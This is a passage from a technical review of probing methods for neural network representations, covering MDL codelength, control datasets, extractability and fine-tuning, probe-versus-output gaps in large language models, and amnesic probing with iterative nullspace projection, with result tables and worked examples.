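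| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

The variational and online codes give similar results, although they account for the probe's complexity in quite different ways. This agreement was not guaranteed, because earlier work on images had found that variational codes compress much worse than online codes.

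On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random control tags than on real tags, but the control tags take 64% more bits to send with the variational code. The accuracy result seems reasonable, although Voita and Titov present this as a case where codelength is right and accuracy is wrong. A word's control tag depends only on the word, while its real tag can depend on the sentence, so a probe given only the word should be more accurate on the control task. The control code is longer because the probe has to learn a separate arbitrary tag for each word type.

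If a corpus has 40,000 word types and each type's random tag carries 4 bits of entropy, Alice has to send at least 160 kilobits on average, however good the representation is. Codelength therefore necessarily penalises control tasks with large vocabularies. It does so without any tuning of the probe, which is useful, but this alone doesn't show that it measures representations well.

The variational code also prunes the probe. For real tags, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers on layer 0, 55 and 35 on layer 1, and 75 and 41 on layer 2. For control tags, it kept 214 and 137 on layer 0, 272 and 260 on layer 1, and 308 and 481 on layer 2. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that ten hidden units are almost enough for real tags, but the pruning found a small probe without a manual search over sizes.

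Voita and Titov then repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight settings and for the real task in two. The code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Variational codelengths for real tags hardly changed between settings: 159–163 kilobits on layer 0, 82–85 on layer 1 and 99–103 on layer 2. Control codelengths were less stable, with the online code on layer 1 ranging from 477 to 790 kilobits.

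They also tried five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the ranking. Layer 1 ranked first by codelength every time. This is good evidence that codelength is reliable for MLPs of this kind, but little evidence about linear probes, because all ten settings were MLPs. A stable ranking can also be wrong, and nobody knows the true ranking of these two layers.

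### Why codelength and selectivity rank the layers differently

Layer 1 ranks ahead of layer 2 by codelength but behind it by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. The accuracies above give a selectivity of 97.5 − 91.9 = 5.6 points on layer 1 and 97.3 − 89.4 = 7.9 points on layer 2.

The disagreement comes from subtracting a control, not from the choice between bits and accuracy, because the same subtraction in bits also favours layer 2. The variational code for control tags is 385 kilobits longer than the code for real tags on layer 1, and 509 kilobits longer on layer 2. Voita and Titov do not subtract a control when they compare layers.

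Anything in the vectors that helps predict the real tags shortens their codelength, including the word's identity. Layer 1's shorter codelength makes it the better choice for building a tagger from few examples, but does not show that it represents more grammar. Selectivity has the opposite weakness, since it lowers the score of any layer where words are easy to recognise. Under conditional probing, layer 1 led by only 0.01 to 0.02 bits per tag, so much of the large difference in codelength probably comes from word identity.

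### Trained and untrained networks

A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. Voita and Titov used seven "edge probing" tasks, in which the probe sees only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text. The tasks are labelling parts of speech, dependencies, named entities, phrase types and semantic roles (such as who performs an action), deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and classifying the relation between two nouns. The table shows accuracy on layer 1 and online codelengths in kilobits.

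| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, word vectors only | Code, random layer 1 | Code, trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 94.0% | 90.3% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% | 84.4% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
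| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation | 75.2% | 69.1% | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The random network's code is longer on every task. For parts of speech, the two networks differ by 2.1 points in accuracy, but the random network's code is 53% longer, so codelength separates them far more clearly than accuracy does.

Voita and Titov conclude from compression ratios (the uniform codelength divided by the actual one) that a random network gains at most half as much from context as a trained one. This holds for the online code on layer 1, but not for every task on layer 2 or with the variational code. For dependency labels on layer 2, the online ratio is 6.4 with word vectors alone, 10.6 with the random network and 13.7 with the trained one, so the random network achieves about 58% of the trained network's gain over word vectors. For parts of speech on layer 1, the corresponding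 variational ratios are 23.4, 41.4 and 54.0, and the random network achieves about 59% of the gain.

On layer 1, the random network's online code achieves 62% of the trained network's saving in bits over word vectors alone for parts of speech and 68% for dependency labels, but only 12% for phrase types and 9% for semantic roles. Mixing neighbouring words with random weights evidently helps a good deal with labels that depend on a word or two nearby. It hardly helps with phrases and roles, so results on those tasks are much better evidence of what ELMo's upper layers learned.

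### How many labels does Alice have to send?

The online code adds up the probe's losses as it learns, so the total depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that changing this size can reverse which of two representations has the shorter codelength. They plot the probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it has learned from. An ordinary probing result is the loss at one point on this curve, mutual information corresponds to the loss with unlimited labels and a sufficiently powerful probe, and codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

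They give an example in which the input is a string of 100 bits and the label records whether the number of 1s at certain unknown positions is odd. One representation is the correct label with errors 10% of the time, and the other is the original string. With the noisy label, the ideal probe needs 0.47 bits per label throughout. With the original string, it needs 1 bit per label until it has seen slightly more than 100 examples. It can then work out which positions matter by solving a system of equations, and it needs no bits for later labels. The noisy representation therefore gives the shorter code for 100 labels (47 bits against 100) but the longer one for 1,000 labels (469 bits against a little over 100).

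The same kind of reversal occurs on ELMo. Whitney and colleagues found that layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labelled words, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's with 474,838. Layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 at both sizes, which supports that part of Voita and Titov's ranking. On handwritten digits, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) gave the shortest code with 60 labels, but with 31,936 labels, features from a network trained on photographs gave a code less than half as long as the autoencoder's.

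Whitney and colleagues also object that codelength always ranks the representations, even if no probe has yet learned to do the task. They therefore ask the researcher to choose a loss ε that counts as success. If L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels, the surplus description length is

Σ max(L(i) − ε, 0),

summed over an unlimited supply of labels. Their second measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which the probe's loss is no higher than ε.

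In the worked example, setting ε to 0.2 bits gives surpluses of 320 bits for A and 540 bits for B, the same as the number of bits estimated for each probe. Sending another 9,000 labels at 0.2 bits each would add 1,800 bits to each codelength but would not change either surplus. The ε sample complexity looks the same for A and B because both probes are first seen to reach 0.2 bits after 400 labels, and this measure does not reflect how badly each probe did before then.

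If the loss never falls to ε, both measures report only a lower limit. With 461 labels, no ELMo layer reached the target of 0.1, so the measures did not rank the layers. With the full dataset, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 still did not reach the target. Layer 2's number is almost exactly twice layer 1's, which suggests that the tests used widely spaced dataset sizes, so the real gap may be smaller.

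Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, object that surplus description length requires an effectively unlimited supply of data and knowledge of the lowest achievable loss. This applies to the version that uses the lowest achievable loss as its target. With a higher target, the data only need to last until the probe reaches it. Their alternative, excess description length, subtracts the loss that the trained model actually achieves on test data:

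excess = online codelength − n × final test loss.

This is close to Voita and Titov's estimate of how much the probe adds to the online code length, but Donoway and colleagues use it to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. The excess is near zero both for a model that already predicts the labels well and for one that learns nothing because the labels are random, so interpreting it also requires the final loss. It still depends on n, which Whitney and colleagues wanted to avoid.

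### Blocks, priors and what is agreed in advance

Both codes only give upper limits on the shortest possible description, so a better coding scheme can lower the number. The choice of where blocks end also affects the result and can hide a difference between representations. If the blocks in the worked example ended only at 400 and 1,000, A and B would both need 400 × 2 + 600 × 0.2 = 920 bits. Voita and Titov reduce this problem by ending the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The first block, which they encode with a uniform code, accounts for only about 5 of the 96 kilobits on layer 1.

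Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, instead updated a single network continuously and replayed earlier examples. For a given amount of computing, this did better than training on blocks, and their codes for several image datasets were much shorter than earlier ones. Codelengths from different schemes are therefore not comparable. The order of the examples also affects the codelength, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every experiment or averaging over several.

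The variational code depends on the prior instead. A prior that favours zeros gives a short code to a probe with few active units, and a different prior would give the same probe a different code length. Voita and Titov changed the probe's size but not the prior, so the stability of their results doesn't show whether they would hold under a different prior.

Neither code counts the information Alice and Bob agreed on in advance. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) treats the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and its settings as part of the model, and argues that their description length matters when comparing very different learners. At the extreme, Alice and Bob could agree to start from a finished part-of-speech tagger. The labels would then take very few bits to send from the first block onwards, even though most of the work went into building the tagger.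 If researchers use the same probe and training procedure on every layer, the uncounted description length is the same for all of them. The ranking can still depend on the probe, because a probe family may suit some layers much better than others. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures share this weakness, and suggest combining several probing algorithms.

### A short code is not evidence of use

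The codelength depends only on the vectors, the labels and the probe. Replacing the network's later layers with ones that don't use the property would not change the message Alice sends Bob. A short code therefore shows that the property is easy to extract, but not that the model's output depends on it. It may still help predict what a model will use after fine-tuning, as Lovering and colleagues (2021) found.

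A property can be easy to extract from a model's internal vectors even when the model handles it poorly in its output. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, gave Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-Bolt pure sine waves with frequencies from 2 to 250 Hz. They used an online code to measure how well its internal vectors distinguish higher from lower frequencies, dividing the range in seven different ways. In all four blocks of the decoder, the part of the network that produces forecasts, the online code needed only a small fraction of the bits that a uniform code would need. But when Chronos-Bolt had to continue the waves, it was accurate only up to about 25 Hz, and its output broke down completely above 130 Hz.

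The root mean squared error in the frequency of the model's output was 137.71 Hz. Always answering 126 Hz, the middle of the range, would give an error of about 72 Hz. The internal vectors evidently distinguish frequencies that the model's forecasts fail to reproduce. But telling high frequencies from low ones is much easier than continuing a wave at the right frequency, and the model used its own forecasts as input, so small errors could accumulate.

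Pagani and colleagues also erased the distinction between high and low frequencies from the vectors. The error rose to at most 140.75 Hz, compared with 145.06 Hz for a model that has lost all information about frequency. The unmodified model's error was already so close to that limit that the test could hardly have shown a large effect.

Work on gender bias has found a similar mismatch between how easily gender can be extracted from a model's vectors and how biased the model's output is. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used biographies to measure how easily a probe can extract a person's gender from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and related models. In all the models, gender became harder to extract over much of the network, then easier again, and was easiest to extract from the last layer. Debiasing methods sometimes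 made a model's output less biased while making gender easier to extract from its vectors. However, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also cite earlier work in which codelength tracked bias in practical tasks better than other internal measures did.

Such studies are harder to compare because they report codelength in different ways. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the actual one, so the 520-bit code in the worked example would score 3.85. Pagani and colleagues report the share of bits saved, which would be 0.74. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the actual codelength divided by the uniform one, which would be 0.26. However, they interpret higher values as more gender information, which makes sense only for the inverse ratio.

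Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, report bits per label, which would be 0.52. They use the online code to evaluate explanations instead of representations. Their explanations give each input word an importance score, and the probe uses the highest scores to predict whether a language model took its answer from the supplied text or from memory. The label describes the model's behaviour, so a short code means the explanation helps an observer predict that behaviour, but it doesn't show that the highlighted words caused the answer.

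Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, trained small networks in seven languages to inflect words written as speech sounds, such as turning "hug" into "hugged". They then used the online code to test for features of the sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. In the vectors for Hungarian sounds, the easiest feature to extract was whether a sound is long or short. This makes sense because nearly every Hungarian sound has a long and a short form, and adding an ending can change one into the other.

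But Astrach and Pinter also trained networks that only had to copy each word unchanged. The features were about as easy to extract from these networks' sound vectors as from the inflection networks', and sometimes easier. Astrach and Pinter suspect that noise in the data explains this. Whatever the cause, copying a word doesn't require information about which of its sounds are long, so the short codes cannot show that the inflection networks rely on these features.

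## Can a model encode a property it does not need?

Astrach and Pinter's copying networks suggest that a representation can hold a property that the network's task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this directly. They trained networks on data where a chosen property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The probes were almost as accurate as probes of networks trained on ordinary data.

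### Training data that make a property useless

The networks' task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The standard dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. Ravichander and colleagues built a control dataset from it by keeping only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense cannot help a network choose between the three answers. They built similar datasets in which all the subjects, or all the objects, are singular. A control dataset changes what the original network learns from, unlike a control task, which changes the labels that the probe learns.

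The control datasets had 69,652 pairs for tense, 102,452 for subject number and 43,178 for object number. For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues trained the same networks on equally large random samples of MultiNLI. One network adds up the word vectors of a sentence. The others are BiLSTMs, which read the sentence in both directions and then average their hidden states, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep only the last state.

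An MLP probe with 200 hidden units then predicted each property from the sentence vectors. The probe's training and test sentences shared none of the words that carry the property, such as the main verbs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. Each cell in the table shows the probe's accuracy first on the network trained on ordinary data, then on the network trained on the control dataset. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

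| Network | Initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pretrained | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | Pretrained | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | Pretrained | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | Pretrained | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |
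| Sum of word vectors | Random | 61.3 / 61.4 | 67.3 / 67.0 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
| BiLSTM, average | Random | 63.8 / 63.1 | 68.5 / 69.1 | 63.9 / 63.8 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | Random | 61.1 / 61.5 | 70.3 / 70.6 | 64.7 / 64.3 |
| BiLSTM, last state | Random | 63.9 / 62.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 | 63.9 / 62.0 |

With pretrained word vectors, making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. The networks in the lower half of the table learned their word vectors from scratch during the inference task. Probe accuracy is much lower for these networks, which suggests that most of the tense information in the upper half came from the pretrained vectors. But it is still above 50%, and the average difference between ordinary and control data is only 0.3 points.

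The experiment does not show that the networks trained on ordinary data needed tense. If tense hardly helps with MultiNLI in the first place, it is unsurprising that removing its variation makes little difference. The more important result is the second figure in each cell. Those networks could gain nothing from distinguishing past from present main verbs, and a probe could still make the distinction. (The rules for selecting sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the property was not perfectly constant.)

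### A letter that carries no information about the task

Real sentences leave some doubt about what a task requires, so Ravichander and colleagues also designed an artificial one. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if both start with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter in some of the strings. They trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 pairs and probed its vectors for whether a string contains c. They varied where c occurred in the training data:

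| Condition | Strings that contain c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of all strings | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that start with a | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that start with a | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100% |

The network solved its task perfectly in all four conditions, and always guessing the majority class would have given the probe 50.2% accuracy. The noise condition gives the clearest result. The network does not need c or anything related to it, yet the probe detects c 90% of the time. The other conditions are less clear-cut than their names suggest. In the uncorrelated condition, c shows which letter the premise starts with, which is half of what the network needs to know. In the partial condition, a string contains c exactly when it starts with a, so a network could solve the whole task by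 checking whether c is in both strings or neither.

### Why unneeded information stays

Training changes a network only in ways that affect its loss, and the loss depends only on the output. Suppose the last step of a network chooses between three labels by computing softmax(Wh + b) from a vector h of 200 numbers. W has three rows, so there are at least 197 independent directions u for which Wu = 0. Let z be a property with the value +1 or −1, and add zu to the vector. The output stays the same:

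W(h + zu) = Wh + zWu = Wh.

If nothing else varies along u, a linear probe can recover z perfectly from the new vector, although z has no effect on the output. Adding z doesn't change the loss either, so training gets no signal to remove it. Information that was in the pretrained word vectors can therefore remain after training on a task that doesn't need it.

A smaller vector leaves less room for information the model does not need. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the BiLSTM's size from 10 to 600 units, its accuracy on the artificial task stayed the same, but probes detected c less accurately in the smaller networks. Making the probe larger did not reliably increase its accuracy.

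A model may also encode a property it does not need because that property is correlated with a useful one. The control dataset for tense keeps only the main verb's tense constant. The tense of other verbs can still vary, and it might help the model decide whether a hypothesis follows. A model that represents tense for those verbs may represent it for main verbs too.

### Which layers matter after fine-tuning?

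Researchers often fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning that they continue training all its weights on a new task. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) found that the BERT layers with the highest probing accuracy for the new task are often not the ones that contribute most to it. They kept BERT's first k layers, replaced the weights in the later layers with random ones, and fine-tuned the whole network. They repeated this for every k from 0 to 12 on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, reasoning about questions (QNLI), and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

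On all three tasks, linear probes were close to chance on the first six layers. But when Tamkin and colleagues kept the pretrained weights in only those layers and fine-tuned on a large dataset, the network did much better than one that started with random weights in every layer. On the question task, nearly all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers. The probes may have been too weak, since they were given only the average of each layer's vectors, and near-chance accuracy is surprising for sentiment, where a single word often determines the answer.

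Tamkin and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing a layer's vectors from its weights. A probe tests what the vectors already hold, whereas fine-tuning starts from the weights and can change what they compute. A layer's weights may therefore be a good starting point for learning a task even if its vectors do not yet separate the answers. With only 500 training examples, fine-tuning cannot change the weights much before it overfits, and its results were closer to the probes' results.

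### Extractable features and what a model learns to use

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) seem at first to contradict this, because they found that extractability does predict what a fine-tuned model relies on. They started from a known failure: after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", even though who does what in a sentence can be read from its vectors with over 90% accuracy. BERT relies instead on word overlap, which usually indicates the right answer in the training data.

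Lovering and colleagues paired a target feature, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. For instance, the target feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature that the noun just before the verb is singular. Both hold in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and only the spurious feature still holds. The experiments varied the share of such counterexamples in the training data from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect.

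They measured extractability with the online code, dividing the codelength of the spurious feature by that of the target feature. A higher ratio means the target feature is relatively easier to extract. Across 20 pairs of features, the rank correlation between this ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The models tended to need fewer counterexamples to rely on the target feature when it was relatively easier to extract. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, T5 tended to rely on it even without counterexamples.

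The evidence is correlational, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, and the 20 pairs come from only three grammatical constructions. But other work suggests the same conclusion. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an earlier finding that image networks usually prefer whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode linearly before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' approach to reinforcement learning.

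These results are compatible with Ravichander and colleagues' because the settings differ. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, both features help to predict the label, and extractability affects which one the model adopts. In a control dataset, the property doesn't help to predict the label, so the model has no reason to adopt it, however easy it is to extract. Lovering and colleagues also measure a feature's extractability before fine-tuning to predict what the model will learn, whereas Ravichander and colleagues probe after training and ask whether the probe's success shows what the model has learned to use.

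Differences in method partly explain the contrast with Tamkin and colleagues. Lovering and colleagues computed codelengths without freezing the model's weights, so their measure reflects how easily the whole network can learn a feature, not just how easily a probe can extract it from fixed vectors. They also fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples, and in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, probing agreed best with fine-tuning when datasets were small.

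### Correct answers that do not reach the output

In large language models, a probe can often find the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inside-Out*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They ranked the answers in two ways, by the probabilities in the model's output and by a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal vectors. Each ranking was scored by how often it placed the correct answer higher in pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

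The probe scored higher than every output-based method on all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 similar questions and the output-based methods did not.

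A probe might also work out the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility for probes that found the correct result of a sum with over 90% accuracy even when the model got it wrong. The vectors might hold only the numbers to be added, with the probe doing the addition. The paper calls it more plausible that the vectors already contain partial information about the result, which the probe refines.

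Some reported gaps are hard to interpret for simpler reasons. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical cases, of which 144 were dangerous. The model's replies identified 45% of the dangerous cases, while a linear probe on its vectors had an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures are not comparable, because only the 45% depends on a particular threshold for calling a case dangerous.

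The source of the cases is another problem. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also added a vector to the model's internal state to make it detect danger more often. At best this corrected 24% of the missed cases, but the failures do not prove that the model leaves the information unused, since the vector may have pointed in the wrong direction.

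### When researchers intervene on what a probe finds

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at least 30 points lower than those trained on the correct labels.

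Ding and Zhang then removed a direction from the vectors of Qwen-7B. They had found it by comparing pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Removing it reduced the difference between the model's outputs for such pairs by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses the direction. However, they chose it because it accounts for the differences between paired vectors, so removing it near the end of the network was bound to make the outputs more alike. Moving the vectors along the direction did not reliably change any answers. The experiment therefore does not show whether the model uses the property that the probe detects.

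In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

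They then removed groups of features while the model judged 1,600 statements it had been told to answer wrongly. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features affected the probe's score more than the shared features did. Much of what the probe uses therefore has little influence on the answer, though more than random features have.

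The method partly explains the size of the difference. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the output is sensitive to them, so a larger effect is expected. The gap was also smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other. The alignment ranking also ignores how active a feature is, although removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When they took activity into account as well, removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score changed 17.6% of the answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses.

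### What success and failure to decode imply

The vector with the added zu proves that a property can be decodable without the model using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accordingly treats carrying information and being exploitable by the model as separate requirements for a representation.

One probe may fail to detect a property that another probe can detect. In their artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained the BiLSTM to solve the task while preventing a second classifier from detecting c. In the noise condition, that classifier did no better than guessing, but a new probe trained on the same network detected c with 94.5% to 100% accuracy. Training had therefore hidden c from one classifier without removing it from the network.

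*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the parts of the image showing the objects, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding vectors changed the answer, although probes could extract little about the count. Replacing a whole vector changes everything it holds, so the middle-layer result doesn't show that the network used the count there. Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing only that property, which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) attempted in a recurrent network and Elazar and colleagues attempted in BERT.

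## How does amnesic probing test whether a model uses a property?

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and measures how this affects the model's performance on its task. Performance should drop if the model uses the property, and if it changes little, the property contributes little to how the model does the task. Elazar and colleagues compare this to ablation tests, in which researchers disable one component of a system and measure what the system loses.

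Amnesic probing splits the model into two parts. An encoder h turns an input x into a vector h(x), and a classifier c turns that vector into a prediction c(h(x)). The intervention replaces h(x) with a version that lacks the property, and c then makes a new prediction with its weights unchanged. In the main experiments, h is BERT up to its last layer, and c is the output layer that gives each word in the vocabulary a probability. These experiments therefore test only whether the output layer depends on the property. An earlier layer could already have used it.

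Amnesic probing edits the vectors and leaves all of BERT's weights unchanged. A researcher could instead edit the input, but nobody can write a sentence whose words have no part of speech. A researcher could also train the network so that a second classifier cannot detect the property, but this changes the encoder, so the results would describe a different model from the one under study.

### Erasing a property with INLP

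Elazar and colleagues edited the vectors with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out* to remove gender from word vectors. INLP starts from a linear probe. With two labels, the probe has one weight vector w, and its score for a representation h is w·h plus a constant. Changing h in a direction perpendicular to w doesn't affect this score. The nullspace of w contains all such directions and is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0.

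INLP moves each representation to the nearest point in the nullspace by subtracting the part of it that lies along w. If w has length 1, the new vector is

Ph = h − (w·h)w, where P = I − wwᵀ.

After the projection, w·(Ph) = 0 for every h, so the probe gives every token the same score. The projection changes little else. It shortens the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, so two tokens that had the same score before the projection stay the same distance apart. With K labels, the probe has K weight vectors, and the projection removes all K directions.

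One projection only defeats one probe. A new probe trained on the projected vectors can often still predict the property from other directions, so INLP repeats the procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the current vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto the nullspace of the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and return to step 2 if it still beats the majority guess.

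Elazar and colleagues stopped adding rounds once a new probe's accuracy on held-out data was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Multiplying the projections together gives a single matrix that erases the property from any new vector in one step. The rounds do not undo each other. If a linear probe starts from zero weights, its final weights are a sum of multiples of its training vectors. After the first round, those vectors all lie in the nullspace of the first probe, so the second probe's weights are perpendicular to the first probe's.

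The method is only meant to stop linear probes from recovering a property. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on the vectors of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy.

### Two rounds in two dimensions

One round may not be enough. For example, suppose nouns and verbs are equally common and each representation consists of two numbers, x and y. The nouns are centred on (1, 0) and the verbs on (−1, 0). Within each class, x and y are normally distributed with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, so a token with an unusually high x tends to have a high y too.

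On its own, y cannot distinguish nouns from verbs, because it averages zero in both classes. A probe that uses only x is 84.1% accurate. But x and y share some of their noise, so subtracting part of y from x cancels some of that noise and separates the classes better. For two normal classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, which here gives (2, −1). The score 2x − y averages 2 for nouns and −2 for verbs, with a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73 in each class. A probe that classifies words with positive scores as nouns and the rest as verbs is 87.6% accurate.

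The first round of INLP removes the direction (2, −1) and leaves the line through (1, 2). The centre of the nouns moves from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and the centre of the verbs to (−0.2, −0.4). The centres are closer together but still distinct, because they did not differ only along the direction that was removed. A second probe can use only x + 2y, which averages 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, with a standard deviation of √7 ≈ 2.65. This probe is right 64.7% of the time, well above the 50% from always guessing the majority class, so INLP needs another round.

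The second round removes the line through (1, 2), and every vector becomes (0, 0). No probe can now tell a noun from a verb, but anything else that the two numbers encoded is also gone. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so they can go through many more rounds before this happens, but with dozens of labels, each round also removes far more dimensions.

### Two controls

Removing hundreds of directions from a vector may hurt a model whatever those directions encode. The random-direction control measures this effect by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. Erasing the property must do more damage than the random removal before Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses it. Otherwise, they conclude that there is no evidence of use.

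The restoration control tests whether erasing the property also removed other information. The directions that INLP finds may also encode something correlated with the property, as a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. To restore the erased label, Elazar and colleagues append 32 numbers to each erased vector, with a different set for each label, and retrain the output layer while the rest of BERT stays frozen. If word prediction recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the erasure also removed something that the label cannot replace.

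Recovery is limited evidence because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the erasure may have removed unrelated information, and the model may use the label to make up for it. The extra training and correct labels also raise accuracy even when nothing has been erased. When they added the labels to intact vectors and retrained in the same way, accuracy rose three to four points above the original 94%. Full recovery therefore means reaching about 97% or 98%.

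Elazar and colleagues chose not to rely on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Probes solve those tasks by recognising words, so applying INLP to the tasks erases the model's ability to tell words apart. The model needs that ability to predict words, so a large drop in performance would not show whether erasing a grammatical property had worked as intended. They still ran this control with the target word hidden, and it did less damage than erasing the real properties but more than removing random directions.

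### Results when BERT can see the word

In the first experiment, BERT receives the whole sentence, as in most probing studies, and its output layer predicts each word from that word's last-layer vector. The task is easy because the word is in the input. Before any property is removed, accuracy is 94.12% on the corpus with part-of-speech and dependency labels and 94.00% on the corpus with the other three properties.

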